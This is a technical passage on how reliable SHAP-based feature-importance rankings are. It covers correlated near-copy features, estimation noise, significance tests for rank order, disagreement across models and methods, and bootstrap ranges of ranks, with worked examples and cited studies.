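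One experiment used 50 features in ten groups of five. All the features in a group had the same true effect, and the correlation within groups ranged from 0 to 0.95. Each of the 50 repetitions at each correlation level used fresh data, tuned an XGBoost model, and ranked the features by mean absolute interventional SHAP. From the lowest correlation to the highest, the spread of importance within a group, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, grew from 0.163 to 0.236. The average rank correlation between repetitions fell only from 0.972 to 0.952.

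This small fall can be falsely reassuring, because the rank correlation would still be about 0.99 if the ten groups kept their places but the near-copies within each group were ordered completely at random.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared how pairs of features ranked across XGBoost models trained with 50 random seeds. They used 20 features in four groups of five. At a correlation of 0.9, two features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Features from different groups swapped in fewer than 2%.

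A difference in true effects can protect the order, but the difference has to be larger when the correlation is stronger:

| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In a second test at a correlation of 0.9, the swaps had already disappeared at a difference of 0.2.

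Real data show the same pattern. In a breast cancer data set, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time. In a set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age was about three times as important. Of 77 public data sets, 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, and 52 had a correlated pair that swapped in more than 10% of models.

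Caraker and colleagues also argue that observational SHAP would not solve the problem for features with equal effects. Their experiment used the SHAP library's interventional mode, so, as they acknowledge, it does not definitively test that claim. Observational SHAP gives exact copies equal scores, whichever copy the model uses. The order of near-copies could still change, but their scores would be almost equal.

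Correlation can push irrelevant features to the top of the ranking. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) averaged the impurity importance of random forests over 1,000 simulations. Features with real effects ranked highest when all features were independent or equally correlated, but noise features ranked highest when some correlations were stronger than others. The paper measured impurity importance rather than SHAP, but its result shows that correlation can distort a ranking in ways other than splitting credit between near-copies.

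### Scoring correlated features as a group

Grouping near-copies removes the need to rank them against one another. The analyst treats A1 and A2 as a single player, either both present or both absent. The group then scores 2a and B scores 1.5b in both models, with either version of SHAP. The method never combines a value of A1 with a different value of A2, so the disagreement about impossible inputs does not arise within the group.

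Even when correlated features are grouped, the problem of correlation remains between groups unless the groups are independent of one another. The analyst also has to decide where a group ends, which is difficult when feature A is correlated with C, and C with D, but A is barely correlated with D. Caraker and colleagues generally group features with correlations above 0.5, but lowered the threshold to 0.3 for a German credit data set. Larger groups tend to rank higher, so a low threshold can put a collection of weak features above a single strong one.

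An analyst who already has separate scores can add them up instead. As with one-hot columns, the analyst must add the signed scores for each sample before taking the absolute value. This gives the A group a mean absolute attribution of 2 in every row of the first table. It also gives 2 for the model with weights of 5 and −3, whereas adding the two features' mean absolute attributions would give 8. But when features interact, the total can differ from the single-player score.

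When the order of features in a group is unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total and describing its members as interchangeable. *Explainable machine learning framework with Granger-based temporal predictive validation*, a study of health insurance spending, shows why this may be necessary. Among its 60 national indicators, 675 of the 1,770 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.70 in absolute value. The mean absolute SHAP ranking from a boosted-tree model had only limited agreement with the ranking by elastic net weights, so the study treats the scores as possible signals about clusters of indicators. "Interchangeable" describes the information in the data, though, and not necessarily how a model uses it. Model 1 would fail without A1 but would be unaffected by the loss of A2.

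### Removing near-copies

Some analysts delete correlated features instead. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) starts with the 25 features that have the highest SHAP importance. In each highly correlated pair, it removes the lower-ranked feature unless that feature is in the top ten, until 20 remain. This assumes that the first ranking is good enough to choose the 25. If a strong measurement has many near-copies, each may receive too little credit to make the top 25, and the correlation check would not include them.

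Deleting A2 from the data and retraining avoids this in the duplicated-feature example, because the new model must give A1 the full weight of 2. Deleting only A2's bar from model 2's chart would leave A1 at 1, still behind B. Known copies are easiest to remove before training. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a data set for monitoring water quality, originally included 20 artificially altered copies of its four sensor channels as extra columns. It now keeps them in separate files, partly because a model could infer a label from a copy of the feature that determined it.

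### Measuring what a feature adds to the others

Conditional importance measures how much a feature improves predictions when the other features are already available. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) compares it with marginal importance, which is the improvement from using a feature alone, and Shapley importance, which averages the improvement over all orders of adding the features. Each measure assumes the best possible model for every set of features, so it describes the data rather than one trained model.

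Suppose that the true outcome is 2·A1 + 1.5·B plus noise, and that each feature has a variance of 1. Measured as the reduction in mean squared error, the values are:

| Measure | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 4 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Conditional importance | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Shapley importance | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

A1 and A2 have the highest marginal importance, but each has a conditional importance of zero because the other makes it redundant. An analyst who deleted both because of those zeros would increase the mean squared error by 4. Testing the two features together avoids this mistake because it measures that increase, compared with 2.25 for removing B.

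Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend choosing the importance measure based on the decision at hand. Marginal importance suits finding a cheap measurement that works on its own, and conditional importance suits deciding whether to collect another measurement. Shapley importance suits dividing credit among several correlated measurements of the same thing.

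## How certain is the order of the features?

Often only the first place or two is certain. A second analyst who repeats the work can get a different order for four reasons:

- Estimation: most algorithms only approximate each attribution score, with some random error.
- Explained samples: the average covers the rows that the analyst happened to have.
- Training: new data, a new random seed or another type of model can change which features the model uses.
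- Attribution method: two methods can rank the features of the same model differently.

Exact Tree SHAP removes estimation error but no other source of variation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran Tree SHAP ten times on the same input and got identical scores, while repeated KernelSHAP runs had a variance of 0.007.

### How noise lengthens a bar

Random errors in signed scores tend to cancel over many samples. Errors in absolute values don't, because an error in either direction makes a score of zero look larger. If the true score is 0 and the estimate has a normal error ε with standard deviation σ, its expected size is

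E|ε| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

For a true score s, the expected size is

E|s + ε| = σ√(2/π) exp(−s²/2σ²) + |s| (1 − 2Φ(−|s|/σ))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The excess over the true size is 0.80σ when s is 0, 0.17σ when s equals σ, and only 0.02σ when s equals 2σ. Noise therefore lengthens short bars the most.

Estimation error can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, for every sample, one feature contributes +1 in half of the feature orders and −1 in the other half, so its true score is 0. A second feature contributes 0.05 in every order. If the analyst estimates each score from 100 random orders, the second feature gets exactly 0.05. The first feature's estimates have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so their mean absolute value is about 0.08 and the first feature ranks higher.

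Using 400 orders per sample helps because it halves the noise and shortens the bar to 0.04. Explaining 10,000 samples instead of 100 only brings the bar closer to 0.08, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Quadrupling the computation per sample is therefore also a simple way to check a bar, since its length will halve if it is made of noise and hardly change if it is made of real scores.

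Noise also inflates the mean squared score, but this is easier to correct. The noise adds its variance, σ², which the analyst can estimate from repeated runs and subtract.

### Testing the order for one input

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether estimation error could explain the order of the features. Suppose that, for one input, the two largest scores are 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.02. An ordinary one-sided test would be too lenient, because the analyst picked the leader after seeing the estimates, and the leader may have won partly by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this. When the leader is compared with the runner-up, the correction doubles the one-sided p-value:

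p = 2[1 − Φ(z)], where z = (a₁ − a₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors. In the example, z is 1.77 and p is 0.077, so the gap between the estimates is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. About 23% more random orders would bring p down to 0.05 if the estimates stayed the same. If the gap were 0.005 instead of 0.05, reaching that level would take 100 times as many random orders, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap.

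The top feature also has to have a significantly larger mean absolute attribution than every lower feature, so the largest p-value from these comparisons determines the test's result. A feature ranked below the runner-up can produce that p-value if its estimate is noisy.

Goldwasser and Hooker describe two ways to test a ranking. To confirm the order, the analyst tests the first-place feature against all those below it, then does the same for the second-place feature, and so on until a test fails. The probability of confirming a wrong order is at most α, the error limit the analyst chose. To confirm only which features belong in the top K, the analyst fixes K in advance and tests each of those features against all the features outside the top K. In both cases, the correct answer is the one that unlimited computation would give for the same model, input and reference.

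The guarantee requires independent, normal and unbiased estimates with known variances. Taking absolute values breaks these conditions, because the absolute value of a normal estimate follows a folded normal distribution and is biased upward. Goldwasser and Hooker flip the sign of each negative estimate and still treat it as normal. This is reasonable for a score several standard errors from zero, since its sign is hardly in doubt, and they expect almost no practical difference for the top features. The bias is larger for scores near zero, so the test is less trustworthy lower in the ranking.

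They tried the tests on neural networks for five data sets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. With error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the share of runs that confirmed a wrong result did not exceed the limit for any input. This was true even for KernelSHAP, whose scores are not fully independent.

But the tests often confirmed few places in the ranking. On a German credit data set with 20 features and a 5% limit, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. With a 20% limit, they confirmed a median of two places and at most six. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), which corrects for the number of pairs compared, tended to confirm fewer.

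If an analyst keeps adding random orders until the test passes, each repeat of the test is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid this problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the analyst repeats it. StableSHAP discards the estimates for any pair that fails and draws a new, usually larger set of random orders for those two features. StableSHAP kept the errors within the limit and was generally faster. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but in nine of ten settings it could not reliably settle the order of the top five features. The error rates include only inputs for which an algorithm succeeded at least 90% of the time, so they describe the easier cases.

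All of these experiments rank the features for one input, not by their average over samples. Goldwasser and Hooker say that the tests can also be used for global scores, including the average absolute SHAP value. That average is unbiased if the scores are exact, although the bars of different features are usually correlated because they come from the same samples. Estimated scores bias the average, which is a more serious problem. In the example with bars of 0.08 and 0.05, the test would treat 0.08 as an unbiased estimate and, with enough samples, confirm the wrong order.

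### How far apart are the scores?

With enough computation, a significance test can confirm even a tiny gap. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure something more immediate: how much the scores of two features overlap from one run to the next. They run an attribution method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two distributions p and q is

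d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, it equals

d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/2σ

The table also gives the chance that a single run puts the two features in the wrong order, if their errors are independent.

| Gap between the means | Distance | Chance of the wrong order in one run |
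|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.55 | 24% |
| 2σ | 0.81 | 8% |
| 4σ | 0.98 | 0.2% |

With a gap of σ, the average of 50 runs would give the wrong order less than one time in a million. The distance would still be 0.55, because it describes single runs.

Conti and colleagues call a method k-stable for an input if k is the largest number for which every pair among the method's top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. They compared methods on 50 inputs from each of four data sets. For a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every input in two of the data sets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two, the SHAP scores hardly changed between runs.

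Like the significance tests, k-stability applies to the ranking for one input. It also measures only repeatability, so a method that gave the same arbitrary scores every time would get a perfect score.

### Which samples the average covers

Even when each score is exact, an average over a sample is uncertain, especially for features with rare but large effects. In the earlier model, the common feature's bar is 1 and the rare feature's is 0.9, so the common feature should rank first. But if the analyst explains only 100 random samples, the rare feature ranks first about 20% of the time, because it only has to be present in at least 13 samples, and the expected number is 10. With 1,000 samples, it ranks first less than 1% of the time.

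To compare two bars, the analyst can take the difference in size for each sample,

D_i = |φ_j(x_i)| − |φ_k(x_i)|

and calculate a 95% interval for its average, which is the mean of D ± 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D. In the example, s is 1.2, so the expected interval is 0.10 ± 0.24 with 100 samples and 0.10 ± 0.07 with 1,000. Separate error bars for the two features can mislead, because they ignore the correlation between the features' sizes. The formula also assumes independent samples. If the data include several rows per patient, the analyst should resample patients instead of rows.

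### Models that predict the same class

Caraker and colleagues found that refitting a model can reorder features that are near-copies of each other. Changing the type of model can alter the order more. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, then kept the test inputs for which all five predicted the same class. For each input, Thackshanaramana compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, which gave 93,510 comparisons in total.

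The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs of models. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In an analysis of 20 of the data sets, 76.8% of the pairs had different features in the top three.

In the Adult income data, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Both lists can be correct because the models are different functions, although they predict the same class. One might give that class a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have identical interventional SHAP scores, whatever their type.

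Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not close the gap if the features interact, because a tree-based model can learn the interaction but a linear model can't.

These figures are for single inputs, and the code printed in the paper ranks signed scores, which puts the feature with the most negative score last. So the figures do not show how often rankings by mean absolute attribution would differ. Part of the gap may also come from the explanation algorithms, since the study used Tree SHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression.

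In one control experiment, XGBoost models trained with different seeds had identical rankings. This is weak evidence that rankings stay the same after refitting, because XGBoost's default settings don't sample rows or columns at random, so the seeds probably produced the same model. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55.

Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) compare rankings by mean absolute SHAP value in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*. Electrospinning uses a high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. They trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict fibre diameter from four settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each setting's rank, and the number of models in which it held each rank, which can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

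| Setting | Mean rank | Standard deviation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.000 | 0.000 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 2.905 | 0.921 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 3.000 | 0.926 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to collector | 3.095 | 0.526 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Concentration ranked first in every model. The other three settings had almost the same mean rank, but flow rate and voltage were usually either second or last, while distance was usually third.

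The average rank correlation between models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. But the average would be 0.6 if every model ranked concentration first and ordered the other three features at random. The same random ordering would also produce the observed average overlap between top-three lists, 0.778. So apart from first place, the models agreed no more than expected by chance overall.

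Some of the disagreement may come from weak models. The best tree ensembles explained nearly 90% of the variance in cross-validation, while the neural networks did worse and varied more. All the models used default or barely tuned settings. Repeating the comparison with only the accurate models would show how much disagreement remains.

### Methods applied to the same model

Ferrere and colleagues found that rankings of a model's features by mean absolute SHAP value and by mean absolute main effect largely agreed. Over five data sets, the average rank correlation was 0.913 for Tree SHAP on XGBoost models. For neural networks, it was 0.934 with KernelSHAP and 0.930 with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP designed for them.

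Despite these high averages, the rankings sometimes differ at the top. For the neural network trained on census income data, the correlation with KernelSHAP was 0.974, but the two measures ranked different features first. Marital status came first by main effect, with 19.9% of the total, and age came second with 15.0%. Age came first by KernelSHAP, with 17.1%, and marital status came second with 16.5%.

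The lowest correlation, 0.762, was for the XGBoost model of bicycle rentals, mostly because of the day of the week, which ranked third by SHAP (9.9% of the total) but seventh by main effect (1.5%). The day probably matters mainly in combination with the hour, since commuters ride at different times from weekend cyclists, and SHAP gives both features a share of that interaction.

A high correlation can hide such differences because the usual formula, Spearman's, gives every place in the ranking the same weight:

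ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j δ_j² / [n(n² − 1)]

where δ_j is the difference between feature j's two ranks and n is the number of features. With 14 features, as in the census data, swapping the top two lowers the correlation by only 0.004. With 100 features, reversing the entire top ten still leaves it at 0.998.

Groups of features with similar bars also raise the correlation between rankings. In an electrical grid data set that Ferrere and colleagues used, the 12 features form three groups of four. Each feature accounts for roughly 13% of the total in the first group, 11% in the second and 1% in the third. If two rankings agreed on the groups but ordered the features within each group at random, their average correlation would be 0.895. For the neural network, the correlations were 0.888 with KernelSHAP and 0.895 with DeepSHAP, so they reflect agreement about the groups and little agreement about the order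 within them.

Reporting the overlap between the top few features avoids this problem, but readers also need the bar lengths. In the XGBoost model of the same grid, the two methods disagreed about which feature ranked first, but the disagreement hardly matters because the top four main effects were all between 13.5% and 13.7%.

Methods can differ more when they define importance differently. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, ranked the columns of databases made up of several linked tables. They used eight prediction tasks, two neural network designs and four methods:

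- Single-column ablation replaces a column with its average or most common value and measures the average absolute change in the predictions.
- Monte Carlo Shapley estimates Shapley values from random orders of the columns.
- KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values by regression.
- Mask learning looks for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

The Shapley values in this study divide up the average absolute change in the predictions. They differ from mean absolute SHAP values because the absolute value is taken before Shapley's formula is applied instead of after.

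Most of the methods produced similar rankings in the four regression tasks, but they agreed much less in the four classification tasks. Mask learning often differed from the rest, partly because it gave many columns the maximum score and the study broke ties alphabetically. In a task about Formula 1 drivers, for example, it gave past finishing position the maximum score, but the alphabetical tie-break ranked that column fourth.

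Monte Carlo Shapley and KernelSHAP also ranked features differently in some tasks, mainly below the top places. With unlimited computation both methods approach the same values, so the disagreement must come from remaining estimation error, perhaps with a larger effect on the order where features have nearly equal values. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues instead attribute it to the way each method estimates the values, because both sets of estimates had stabilised.

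Single-column ablation often ranked features similarly to the Shapley methods and was typically about nine times faster than KernelSHAP, so it is a quick second method for checking a ranking.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Instead of a single place, an analyst can report a range of ranks for each feature. To describe one deployed model, the analyst should keep that model and resample only the explained rows. To describe what a training process tends to learn from this kind of data, the analyst should also refit the model:

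1. Set aside some rows for explanation. Choose the output, reference and attribution method, and put near-copies into groups.
2. Draw a training set of the original size from the remaining rows, with replacement. Repeat the whole fitting process on it, including any tuning, with a new random seed.
3. Draw the rows to explain from those set aside, again with replacement. Compute exact scores, or use enough computation per sample that a fourfold increase hardly changes the bars.
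4. Average the absolute scores and record the length and rank of every bar.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times.
6. For each feature, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks. For each pair of neighbours, report how often their order reversed.

This check is broader than the φ-table's stability measure, which refits a regression but not the model. Repeating the procedure with the model fixed shows how much of the variation comes from the explained rows alone.

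The ranges can be too narrow when features are nearly tied. A more cautious approach tests every pair of features, using the difference between their bars and the standard deviation of that difference across the runs, and corrects the p-values for the number of pairs. A feature's best rank is then one plus the number of features significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it. For example, if four features have bars of 0.50, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05, and only the middle two are not significantly different, their ranges are 1, 2–3, 2–3 and 4. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so the correction can make the ranges wide.

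Resampling can't reveal an error that recurs in every run. For example, estimation noise inflates the mean absolute attributions of the same features each time, and an uninformative feature with many distinct values can rank high in every refit.

If the analyst also tries other attribution methods or types of model, reporting their ranges of ranks side by side is better than pooling them, because a pooled range depends on how many models of each type the analyst included. Across the 21 electrospinning models, the simple range of ranks would be 1 for concentration and 2–4 for each of the other settings.
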